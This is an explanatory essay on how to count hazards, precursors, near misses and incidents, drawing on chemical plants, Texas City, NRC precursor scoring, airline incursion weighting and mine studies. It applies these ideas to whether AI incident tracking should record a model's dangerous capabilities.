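# Whether AI safety tracking should count dangerous capabilities before any harm occurs

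## How chemical plants separate hazards, precursors, near misses and incidents

AI safety tracking means recording the harm that AI systems do and the dangers they pose. It is an open question whether the record should include a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to write working attack code, before it has hurt anyone. The answer depends on whether counting hazards before they cause harm helps predict severe outcomes better or mainly adds noise.

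A chemical plant may hold enough toxic or flammable material to kill hundreds of people and still run for forty years without a serious release, so its managers would learn almost nothing about the danger from a record of deaths alone. The industry therefore keeps separate records of hazards, precursors, near misses and incidents.

### One tank, from hazard to incident

Take an outdoor tank of pentane, a light liquid that boils at 36 °C and gives off a vapour that ignites easily. The full tank is a hazard, meaning a standing source of possible harm. It is a state, so it has no date, and it lasts as long as the pentane stays in the tank. A hazard in CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) is likewise an inherent chemical or physical characteristic that could cause damage. (CCPS is the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body that the American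 Institute of Chemical Engineers founded in 1985.)

A barrier is anything that stops a hazard from causing harm, whether a piece of equipment or a rule. This tank's barriers are an alarm for high liquid level, a relief valve that opens before pressure can burst the shell, a dike around the base to hold a spill, and a rule that keeps vehicles away.

Suppose the float in a tank's level alarm corrodes and sticks. Nothing has leaked, but one safety barrier no longer works. The stuck float is a precursor, meaning an event or condition that removes part of the protection against an accident. Chemical engineers use the word more loosely. The Center for Chemical Process Safety applies it to small leaks and to a rising number of near misses, and its glossary does not define it.

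A week later an operator overfills the tank. No alarm sounds, pentane spills into the dike, and the wind carries the vapour off before anything ignites it. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A near miss is one kind of precursor. The stuck float was also a precursor, but not a near miss, because nothing had yet happened that could have hurt anyone.

If a truck had been idling beside the dike, the vapour might have ignited and killed the driver. The spill would then have been an incident, an event that caused harm, and the only difference would have been where somebody parked. CCPS likewise says that near misses in general are a few seconds or a few metres from ending in a death. It also uses the term "near miss incidents", so a total of incidents in an industry document may include events that harmed nobody.

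### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, a very similar sequence killed 15 people and injured 180 at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Operators were restarting a unit that made petrol components after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre distillation tower without drawing any off. The tower's level instrument covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres, and it showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. A second, independent alarm failed to sound.

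Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves for six minutes. The valves discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, whose stack vented straight into the open air. The drum filled and liquid shot out of the stack. An idling diesel pickup about eight metres from the drum probably ignited the vapour cloud. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed within 37 metres of the drum.

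The Board documented eight earlier near misses, all serious releases from the same blowdown system between 1994 and 2004. Two involved fires, and in six, flammable vapour formed a cloud at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited. One of the eight, in February 1994, began when another tower in the unit overfilled. It is unclear how many the refinery's owners investigated, because the Board's report gives the number as none in one place, two in another and three in a third. Three of the releases were not in any BP database, and the other five were recorded as environmental releases.

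In more than three-quarters of the overfilled tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level instrument. BP had software for logging this kind of deviation, but nobody had set an upper limit for the level in that tower or switched on the feature that would have sent reports to managers.

Managers did watch the injury rate. In July 2004 the refinery told a visiting BP executive that its rate of recordable injuries was its "best ever". This rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, and BP counted a death the same as an injury. Losses of containment, which are unplanned or uncontrolled releases of material from the tank, pipe or vessel meant to hold it, rose at the site from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this figure but did not use it to manage the site.

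At the Board's urging, BP set up an outside panel to examine all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, James Baker, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence". The panel explained that worker injuries and process accidents tend to have different causes. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one worker at a time, and a company can reduce them with training and better habits. Explosions come from corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, so a refinery can steadily reduce falls while its alarms deteriorate.

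Texas City is strong evidence that an injury rate can mislead, but weaker evidence that a count of releases would have given warning. Investigators studied this refinery closely because it had exploded, and nobody has looked as hard at refineries where releases rose by half and no major accident followed.

### API Recommended Practice 754

The Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union write a national standard for measuring process safety. It asked for lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, and leading indicators, which are meant to change before harm occurs. Some indicators were for nationwide public reporting and others for use at individual sites.

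The standard that followed, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first appeared in 2010 and reached its third edition in August 2021. It sorts indicators into four tiers. CCPS uses the same tiers in its guide, and the two organisations revise their texts together.

Tier 1 covers the most serious losses of containment. A release is Tier 1 if it causes a death, an injury that keeps a worker off the job, the hospital admission of a member of the public, an officially declared evacuation, or a fire or explosion that costs the company at least $100,000. A release above a set amount within any one hour is also Tier 1, even if it hurts nobody. Tier 2 covers less serious events, such as an injury that needs more than first aid, a fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000, or a smaller release.

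The amounts depend on the material and on whether the release is outdoors. Some of the outdoor thresholds are:

| Material released within one hour | Tier 1 starts at | Tier 2 starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Gases in the most toxic class | 5 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Gases in the next class, such as chlorine | 25 kg | 2.5 kg |
| Flammable gases | 500 kg | 50 kg |
| Highly flammable liquids that boil above 35 °C, such as pentane | 1,000 kg | 100 kg |
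| Strong acids and bases | no Tier 1 amount | 1,000 kg |

Indoors, where vapour collects and people have fewer ways out, the Tier 1 amounts are a tenth of these and the Tier 2 amounts are half. The overfilled pentane tank would count as a Tier 1 event if it lost a tonne, about 1,600 litres, even if the dike contained all of it and nothing caught fire. So even the industry's most backward-looking measure includes some events that harmed nobody.

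The 2021 edition also requires companies to score each Tier 1 event for severity, with 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories. A release just over the threshold scores 1 point for quantity. The death of one worker scores 9, and several deaths score 27.

Tier 3 covers challenges to the barriers, where the plant moved towards a release and something stopped it, or an inspector found a barrier in bad condition. CCPS gives dozens of examples, including a relief valve opening, an automatic shutdown tripping, a relief valve failing to open at its set pressure during a test, an emergency vent pipe found completely blocked with rust scale, and a snow plough grazing a gas line. Tier 3 also includes releases too small for Tier 2.

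Tier 4 measures how well a site keeps up its own safety work, mostly in percentages. A company might track the share of safety-critical inspections finished on time, the share of operating hours a plant runs with failed safety-critical equipment, or the share of safety recommendations past their due date. At Texas City, one such measure, the completion rate for process safety action items, fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The manager responsible said the decline began when the company dropped the measure from its bonus formula.

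API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at each facility. CCPS's reason is that Tiers 3 and 4 depend too much on the particular site to be used for comparing companies. For example, a refinery with twice as many relief valves will log more openings but is not necessarily more dangerous.

CCPS expects lower-tier events to warn of upper-tier ones. In its view, a Tier 2 release reveals a weak barrier that could later allow a Tier 1 release, so the same event is both a lagging indicator of the small harm it caused and a leading indicator of something worse. Researchers can test this prediction against accident statistics.

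### What a count needs before anyone can compare it

Event totals can be compared only if everyone counts the same things, so CCPS devotes about thirty pages to borderline cases. If a worker slips on a chronically oily floor and misses a day of work, that is not a process safety event. The same injury is a Tier 1 event if the worker slips while responding to a small leak, but an ordinary workplace injury if the worker slips several hours later, during the clean-up.

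Changes in definition can also create false trends. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and dropped spills of moderate acids and bases from Tier 2, because such spills tended to do less damage than releases of toxic or flammable material. Reported totals may fall as a result, but CCPS points out that this would not mean less was spilled.

Plants also differ in size, so the standard measure is the number of Tier 1 events per 200,000 hours worked at the site, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, calculates injury rates on the same base. But hours worked measure the size of the workforce and have little to do with the amount of chlorine on site, so a highly automated plant will show a higher rate than a labour-intensive one with the same number of leaks.

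CCPS asks that an indicator include enough data to show change in either direction, but a single site seldom has enough Tier 1 events for that. A plant with 2,000 full-time workers logs about four million hours a year. One Tier 1 event gives it a rate of 0.05, and a second doubles the rate to 0.10, though the difference may be luck. A plant with no events has a rate of zero whether it is well run or close to a major accident. The lower tiers are useful mainly because they have many more events.

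### How wide a near miss can become

Near misses are plentiful but loosely defined. CCPS's working definition has three elements: an unexpected event or the discovery of a potentially unsafe situation, a reasonable potential for it to escalate, and serious consequences if it had. Because a discovery is enough, the definition covers conditions as well as events. In the detailed examples, any demand on a safety system counts, even if a relief valve opened as designed. So does a temperature or pressure that goes outside the range for product quality but stays within safety limits. An inspection finding can count if it leads the plant to inspect more often.

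The lower boundary is vague too. An out-of-date operating procedure would normally count in Tier 4, which includes the percentage of procedures that staff have reviewed on time. But CCPS states that no defined line separates Tier 3 from Tier 4, and it lets each company decide what to call a near miss. Near-miss logs may therefore differ between companies, with some including burst pipes and near-disasters and others listing mostly paperwork problems.

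A total built this way is hard to interpret on its own, because an increase can be a bad sign or a good one. CCPS treats a growing number of near misses as a warning that something worse may be coming. It also reports that when a company starts a near-miss programme, an increase is at first a good sign, because staff are starting to notice and report problems.

### The register of hazards

None of the four tiers records the pentane tank itself, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program does. A site with more than a threshold amount of a listed substance in a process must file a plan with the agency, which must include an estimate of how far a worst-case release could reach. The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, or about 1,130 kg.

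The European Union's Seveso rules, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976, also regulate sites according to the dangerous chemicals they hold. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it must also produce a safety report. These duties apply even if the site has never had a spill, and they end if it gets rid of the chlorine.

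Chlorine thus appears in two records, as a hazard when it is stored and as an event when it is released. A release of 25 kg in an hour adds one to the count of Tier 1 events. A store of 1,130 kg that has never leaked puts the site on the federal register but adds nothing to that count.

Because each event has a date, a plant can add up its events and divide the total by hours worked. An entry in the hazard register, such as a full tank, describes a quantity at a place over a period. To add the tank to the event total, someone would have to decide whether to count it once, once a day or once per inspection, and the resulting rate would reflect that decision more than the danger.

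Event counts also help estimate how often something happens, and an inventory helps estimate how bad it would be. Risk is usually calculated by multiplying the two. CCPS notes that the state of the barriers often determines the frequency, while the inherent hazards of the material often determine the consequences. An inventory alone is a poor guide to frequency, because most sites that hold a dangerous quantity of a material never have a major release.

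After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA identify the plants at greatest risk of catastrophe using both indicators of process safety performance and the information that the Environmental Protection Agency collects under its Risk Management Program. OSHA had been concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates.

### Why an AI capability resembles inventory

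A dangerous capability in an AI model is more like the full tank than the leak. A model that can write working attack code has that ability for as long as somebody can run the model, whether or not anyone asks for the code. The ability has a level and an exposure, meaning how many people, systems or malicious users it can reach and for how long. Refusals by the model and limits on who may use it are barriers. An event occurs when a user gets past a refusal and obtains the code, and an incident occurs when somebody uses the code to shut down a hospital.

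The comparison is imperfect. A plant can weigh its chlorine, but testers have to infer a model's capabilities from its performance on the tasks they set. Anyone who has a model's files can also copy them, whereas chlorine can only be moved from one tank to another.

Neither difference makes the capability an event, because it does not happen at a particular time. If ten laboratories each confirm that one model can write attack code, there is still one hazard, just as a tank inspected ten times is still one tank. A database that logged each confirmation as an incident would show danger rising when only the amount of testing had increased.

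## What probability theory says about counting warnings of rare disasters

A plant that has run for 20 years without a disaster has an observed disaster rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. Statisticians ask how high it could be before such a record became surprising. If disasters strike independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in 20 years is e^(−20r). That chance falls to 5% when 20r is about 3, so r is about 0.15 a year. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the record cannot rule out an average of one disaster every seven years.

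James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this shortcut, the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983. After n trials without an event, the upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient.

The upper bound on the disaster rate falls slowly as years pass without a disaster. To show that disasters happen less than once per 1,000 plant-years, an industry would need 3,000 plant-years without one. A clean record also does little to distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones. A plant with a true disaster rate of 1 in 100 a year has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a disaster, and a plant ten times safer has a 98% chance.

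We can learn little more about safety from a handful of disasters than from none. If two equally safe airlines had five fatal crashes between them, there would be a 6% chance that all five happened to the same airline. Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) therefore warn in *Airlines as Baseball Players* that even a lopsided split of crashes is unlikely to be statistically significant.

The upper bound is a pessimistic figure rather than a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommend starting from everything already known about the risk. Precursors are one source of such knowledge.

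### Adding precursors to the estimate

Suppose the same plant recorded 40 precursors in its 20 years, such as failed alarms and overfilled tanks. Each has a conditional probability of harm, which is the chance that it would have led to the disaster. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of disasters from the 40 precursors is 0.04 in 20 years, or 0.002 a year. That rate is equivalent to one disaster every 500 years and is 1/75 of the rule-of-three bound.

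The whole improvement comes from the figure of 1 in 1,000, which nobody could derive from the plant's own record. None of the 40 precursors ended in disaster, so by the rule of three the chance that a precursor leads to disaster could be as high as 3/40. At two precursors a year, that allows up to 0.15 disasters a year, the same bound that the clean record gave without counting precursors. Counting precursors narrows the estimate only if somebody knows from other plants, experiments or engineering how often such events turn into disasters.

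An error in that probability changes the answer by the same factor. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the expected number of disasters at the plant is 0.02 a year, and if it is 1 in 10,000, only 0.0002. Chance variation in the count matters much less. With 40 precursors recorded, the long-run average could plausibly be from 29 to 54 per 20 years, which would put the answer between about 0.0014 and 0.0027.

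Such an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 comes from two remaining barriers, a valve that fails 1 time in 20 and an automatic shutdown that fails 1 time in 50. Multiplying these rates assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the fire that threatens the plant also damages the shutdown's wiring, the shutdown might fail 1 time in 5, which raises the combined chance to 1 in 100. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) makes the general point that a safety system's failure probability will usually differ between normal and accident conditions, so routine tests, which take place in normal conditions, may give the wrong figure for an accident.

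The calculation also leaves out any disaster that starts in a way nobody records as a precursor. Even so, Bier and Yi (1995) consider precursor data helpful where accident data are sparse. They compared several formulas of this kind in simulations in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has scored precursors by their conditional probability since 1979. A committee reviewing the first full risk study of commercial reactors had recommended something similar in 1978. The next year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer.

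NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. By law, plants must report failures of safety equipment and other departures from their licence conditions. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, checks each report against a list of serious problems, such as losing power from the grid, and discards about 85 percent of the reports. For the rest, an NRC analyst uses a computer model of the plant that maps how failures could combine to damage the reactor core. The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed in the model, and allows for repairs and other steps the operators could have taken. The model then calculates the chance that the remaining protection would have failed too.

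The NRC calculates this chance in two ways. If an event such as an unplanned reactor shutdown started an accident sequence, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but had not yet been needed, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time it was out of action, so a pump scores higher the longer it stays broken.

The NRC normally counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000,000. It calls the event an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. For events that start an accident sequence, the lowest threshold is instead the plant's own score for a lasting loss of its normal cooling, if that score exceeds 1 in 1,000,000.

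NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes cases whose scores differ greatly from first impressions. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, an operator mistakenly closed a valve and disabled one set of cooling pumps while the other was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event did not qualify as a precursor. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana, which shut down the reactor, scored 6 in 1,000,000, below that plant's threshold of 18 in 1,000,000. At Catawba in South Carolina, a ventilation fan controller in an emergency generator's room had been faulty for 274 days, and that event did qualify.

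Scores at the top of the scale are thousands of times higher. In 2002, cracked nozzles, a damaged reactor vessel head and other faults at Davis-Besse in Ohio scored 6 in 1,000. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC put the chance of core damage from a fire like the one at Browns Ferry, Alabama, at 39%.

With differences this large, a plain count is a nearly useless measure of total risk. NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two contributed as much risk as 67 of the others. If NRC had overestimated every score tenfold, the total would be wrong, but the two would still account for 65% of it. Scores can help to rank events even when their absolute values are unreliable.

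Changing a threshold can also change a count without much effect on the total risk. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), a history of the programme, reports 63 precursors for 1987, when NRC first separated out those that each added less than 1 in 1,000,000 to the risk. These 30 precursors made up nearly half the count, but together they added at most 30 in 1,000,000 to the year's risk, less than a third of what any one of the ten most serious precursors added.

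The estimates from the programme's early years differ even more sharply from the counts. Sattison gives 169 precursors for 1969–79 and 58 for 1980–81. The estimated rate of core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years was 2.3 in the first period and 0.16 in the second. Sattison calls the yearly number of precursors about the same in both periods, though the totals work out at 15 and 29 a year, with more reactors running by 1980. By either description the yearly count did not fall, while the estimated risk fell by a factor of 14. Sattison attributes the fall in risk to more reliable systems and extra protection after Three Mile Island.

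NRC originally estimated 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for the earlier period, including the meltdown itself. NRC (1983) acknowledged that the estimate was controversial because it was comparatively high, and the industry's safety institute assembled a team to review it.

Later experience provides a rough check on these estimates. US power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without severe core damage. At 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least nine would be expected in that time, compared with fewer than one at 0.16. The record therefore fits the lower estimate, but it would fit an estimate ten times lower just as well.

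### Barnett's weighting of runway incursions

The NRC has an engineering model of each plant. Without one, analysts can estimate conditional probabilities from what happened after similar events, as Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did for US airlines. Fatal crashes are too rare to show trends clearly. In his slides *Airlines as Baseball Players*, Barnett calculates that if crashes happen at random and average one a year, a given year has a 37% chance of no crashes, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more.

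Barnett wanted to use less serious events without giving each one equal weight ("one event, one vote"), which would treat mild and extreme danger alike. He adapted a method from the Oakland Athletics baseball team to score each event by the average outcome of similar past events, regardless of its own outcome. He measures outcomes in full-crash equivalents, the fraction of a flight's passengers who die.

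One of Barnett's examples is the runway incursion, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Under the official severity classes given in Ison's *Analysis of Runway Incursion Trends* (2020), a collision was narrowly avoided in class A, there was significant potential for one in class B, and there was ample time or distance to avoid one in class C. Barnett assumes, for illustration, that 2% of class A incursions kill passengers on a scheduled flight, and that half the passengers on that flight die. Each class A incursion then has a score of 0.01, and a year with seven of them has a score of 0.07 even if nobody was hurt.

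The actual figures for 1994–2007 are 199 incursions in class A, 297 in class B and 1,152 in class C, with three fatal incursions. Barnett lists three ways of dividing the risk among the classes: assign it all to class A, treat every incursion alike, or give class A the most weight and class C the least. The table below applies each method to fatal incursions. The graded weights of 100, 10 and 1 and the two years being compared are illustrative.

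| Weighting | Chance that a class A incursion is fatal | Class B | Class C | Expected fatal incursions in a year with 20 A, 20 B and 60 C | In a year with 5 A, 25 B and 120 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 1 in 66 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| All alike | 1 in 549 | 1 in 549 | 1 in 549 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Graded | 1 in 80 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

If all incursions count equally, the year with 150 looks 50% more dangerous than the year with 100. Under the graded weights, it looks about 60% safer because it had fewer close calls. Three deadly events are too few to determine which weights are right. Even if class A incursions carry all the risk, the probability that one turns deadly could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.4%, given the role of chance in so few events.

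Barnett and three students applied the method to roughly 5,000 incidents and accidents from 1994 to 2008. Based on actual deaths, the risk per flight was 1 in 129 million in 1999 and 1 in 9.3 million in 2003, which makes 1999 look about 14 times safer. The adjusted risk was 1 in 5.8 million in 1999 and 1 in 10.2 million in 2003, which makes 1999 the more dangerous year. Nobody died in 2007, but the adjusted risk was 1 in 14.8 million.

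The adjusted figures are steadier, as averages usually are, but this does not prove that they predict deaths better. Barnett does not report testing them against later years, and says the method required several judgement calls, none of them obviously correct.

The risk of mid-air collisions was even harder to estimate. Scheduled US aircraft had 65 critical near collisions over the period but no actual collisions. By the rule of three, the chance that such a near collision ends in a crash could be anything up to 3/65, or almost 5%. Barnett considered an estimate of zero artificial but saw serious difficulties in choosing any other number. Anyone scoring warnings of an AI catastrophe that has never happened would face the same problem.

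### When extra reports add noise

Adding unrelated reports to a count of serious precursors weakens its correlation with the underlying risk. Suppose the monthly count has a correlation of 0.6 with the risk, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 that they have no linear relationship. If the added reports are unrelated to both the risk and the serious precursors, and their monthly total has three times the variance of the original count, the combined count has four times the original variance and therefore twice the standard deviation. Its covariance with the risk is unchanged, so the correlation halves to 0.3. In general, adding unrelated reports with k times the variance divides the correlation by √(1 + k).

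The share of the variation in risk that the count can explain is the square of the correlation, so when the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3, that share drops from 36% to 9%. Irrelevant reports could plausibly cause a drop this large. If the useful count averages 10 a month and typically varies by about 3, adding an average of 30 irrelevant reports a month, arriving at random, is enough.

Some incident reports may even be evidence of safety. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed on an abandoned airstrip with only minor injuries on board. Barnett (2007) notes in *Measure for Measure* that many people found this more reassuring than horrifying. The pilots' skill had prevented a disaster after the fuel checks failed. Barnett also found that US airlines' yearly accident rates, which mostly reflect nonfatal accidents, were slightly negatively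 correlated with passengers' risk of death.

The dilution comes from adding the reports together. If the irrelevant reports go in a separate column, the useful count keeps its correlation of 0.6, and a forecaster can ignore the other column. Dilution is therefore a reason to keep AI capabilities out of the incident total, but not to leave them unrecorded.

Recording warnings in separate columns can also produce false predictors, particularly when there are few disasters to test the columns against. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated indicators and accepts any result that would arise by chance 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to predict disasters.

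A warning can also be good at detecting danger and still usually be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 plants will have a disaster in the next year unless someone intervenes, the base rate is 1%. A warning with 90% sensitivity flags nine of those 10 plants. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it also flags 99 of the 990 safe plants. Only nine of the 108 flagged plants, about 8%, are in danger.

The warning is still informative, since it raises the estimated risk from 1% to 8%, while the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.1%. Whether an 8% risk justifies action depends on the costs. If an inspection costs $100,000 and reliably prevents a disaster that would cost $100 million, inspecting all 108 plants costs $10.8 million and prevents about $900 million in losses. Closing all 108 plants would be much harder to justify.

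The same warning is much weaker evidence when the disaster is rarer. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than one warning in 1,000 is right. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) therefore recommends combining a probabilistic risk analysis with the signal's rates of false positives and false negatives. Without those rates, readers of a list of AI warnings could not judge how seriously to take any one of them.

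### Hazard, exposure, barriers and severity

Precursor scores concern events and broken equipment. A dangerous capability is a standing hazard, and estimating its contribution to risk takes a slightly different calculation:

risk = hazard × exposure × chance that the barriers fail × severity

Suppose an AI model could write working attack code in half of all attempts if nothing stopped it. Malicious users make 200 attempts a year, the barriers fail 1 time in 1,000, and each successful attack does $10 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.5 × 200 × 0.001 × $10 million, or $1 million a year. If the next version would always succeed without barriers, but its barriers fail only 1 time in 10,000, the expected loss drops to $200,000 a year. The more capable model is safer in this example, though a test of capability alone would rank it as more dangerous.

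Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They call model capabilities sources of risk and treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output should be expressed as likelihood and harm. They also warn that attempts to quantify risk often neglect dependencies between probabilities. For example, a more capable model may attract more malicious users, so doubling its capability could more than double the risk.

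If any factor in the product is zero, the risk is zero, so the absence of a required capability is more informative than its presence. Suppose a type of disaster requires a capability that half of all models have, and the average model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster. Learning that a model lacks the capability lowers its chance to zero, while learning that it has the capability only doubles the chance, to 1 in 500. If only one model in 20 had the capability, finding it would raise the chance to 1 in 50. As a capability spreads, it becomes less useful for telling models apart, even if the total danger is growing.

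The reassurance depends partly on the capability being necessary for the harm. A site without chlorine may still release ammonia, and a criminal who cannot get attack code from one model may get it from another model or a hired programmer.

The other assumption is that the capability is absent. If testers make 100 independent attempts and all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, about 300 of 10,000 attempts by real users would succeed. The 3% bound applies to users only if the testers try as hard and as cleverly as they do.

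NRC's programme suggests how hazards and precursors are related. The fuel in a reactor core is the source of the danger, but NRC does not count it as a precursor. Instead, NRC includes the fuel in the plant's risk model and uses that model to score failures of protection. Similarly, the risk model for an AI system would include the system's ability to write attack code. A fault that disabled the system's refusals would be a precursor, and its score would depend on that ability and on how long the fault lasted.

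### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

The calculations so far assume that nobody responds to a warning, but warnings are meant to prompt a response. Of the 108 flagged plants, nine were heading for disaster. If inspectors visit all 108 and prevent eight of the nine disasters, only one flagged plant has a disaster. An analyst who later looked only at the outcomes would put the probability of disaster given a warning at 0.9%, when it would have been 8% without the inspections.

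If the inspectors prevent all nine, the only disaster happens at a plant that had no warning. Going by the records, a useful warning would then look like a sign of safety.

This distortion is probably greatest for familiar dangers. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports research showing that airlines learn from near misses of kinds known to have caused accidents, but may miss the lessons of other kinds. Past accident rates could therefore understate the danger of the near misses that airlines take most seriously.

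The NRC's scores largely avoid the problem because analysts base them on the plant's condition at the time of the event, so a repair the following week does not reduce the score. Where analysts have to rely on outcomes, they need a record of who acted on each warning, when, and what they changed. They can then compare prompt responses with delayed ones in similar cases.

The same reasoning can excuse a bad forecast, because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say the warning prevented it. That claim is credible only if the forecaster specified in advance what would happen without action, and someone then did something that could plausibly have prevented the disaster.

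### Probabilities from an earlier generation of technology

Conditional probabilities also go out of date. NRC did not begin analysing the 1982–83 precursors until 1994. When it circulated a draft, it cautioned that changes in design and operation might have made some of those events much less likely, or even impossible. The models could also be out of date. NRC's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event*, on a 1993 event, notes that plants had added safety equipment and emergency procedures that the basic models did not yet include.

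Sattison considers it inappropriate to draw overall risk trends from the programme's reports because NRC changed its selection criteria and models so often. The early models used the same few diagrams for every reactor of a given type. By 1994 NRC had 75 plant-specific models for a fleet of more than 100 reactors. Sattison thinks that for such a programme to work well, the industry needs consistent reporting and risk models mature enough for people to trust that they include the important ways an accident could develop.

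AI developers replace their models within months, and Touzet and colleagues describe a field with little historical data and systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their design. Suppose that one in 1,000 successful attempts to get past a model's refusals led to serious harm last year. That figure could be too high for this year's model if the developer has added other barriers, or too low if the model gives more useful answers once its refusals fail. It may also change more for some kinds of misuse than for others, so even last year's ranking of warnings may not apply to the new model. In the nuclear industry, the estimated accident rate fell 14-fold from the 1970s to 1980–81 with no fall in the number of precursors, even though the reactors stayed largely the same.

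## What accident records show in mines, chemical plants and airlines

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still use. For every accident that caused a major injury, he counted 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. The usual picture is a triangle, with the major injury at the top and the 300 harmless accidents along the base.

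The triangle stands for two claims. The first is that minor events outnumber severe ones and come before them, so a rise in small accidents is a warning of a large one. The second is that small and large accidents have the same causes, so a company that prevents the small ones will also prevent the large ones. If both are true, there is a strong case for counting harmless events.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because the records of the roughly 50,000 accidents behind it are no longer available. Even a correct ratio would not show whether minor events at a site predict severe ones there. Suppose one factory has 329 slips and scrapes in a year and no major injury, and another has a fatal explosion and nothing else. Their combined records match the ratio, but the slips at the first factory did not predict the explosion at the second. Testing this properly requires following individual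 sites to see whether those with more minor events go on to have more severe ones.

### Near misses and deaths in US mines

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) applied this test to 27,446 US mines. Mines suit it because the law requires them to report certain dangerous events even if nobody gets hurt. These include roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, floods, hoist failures, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes.

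For each mine and each year from 2000 to 2012, the researchers counted these near misses and three grades of injury. They checked whether anyone died at the same mine the following year. Deaths occurred in 668 mine-years, roughly one in 300.

For each fatal mine-year, there were about 2 permanently disabling injuries, 149 injuries that kept workers from their normal work for days, 71 lesser injuries that needed medical treatment, and 33 near misses. These totals do not form a triangle. Near misses are scarce because mines have to report only the serious ones, so the shape of any such triangle depends partly on the reporting rules.

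Even so, mines averaged 1.76 near misses in the year before a year with a death, compared with 0.12 before other years. Part of that gap comes from size, since larger mines tend to have more near misses and more deaths. Per 200,000 hours worked, the averages were 1.21 and 0.18, which is still nearly a sevenfold difference. The rate of lost-day injuries was only twice as high before years with a death as before other years.

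The main results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.08 means that the odds of a death in one year are 8% higher for each additional event the year before. The table also shows results from a follow-up study, *Lagging or leading?* by Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), which covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017.

| Each additional event in the previous year | 2000–2012, no adjustment | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours and the other events | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours only |
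|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Injury with medical treatment but no lost days | 1.19 | 1.01, not significant | 1.04 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01, not significant | 1.02 |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | not significant |

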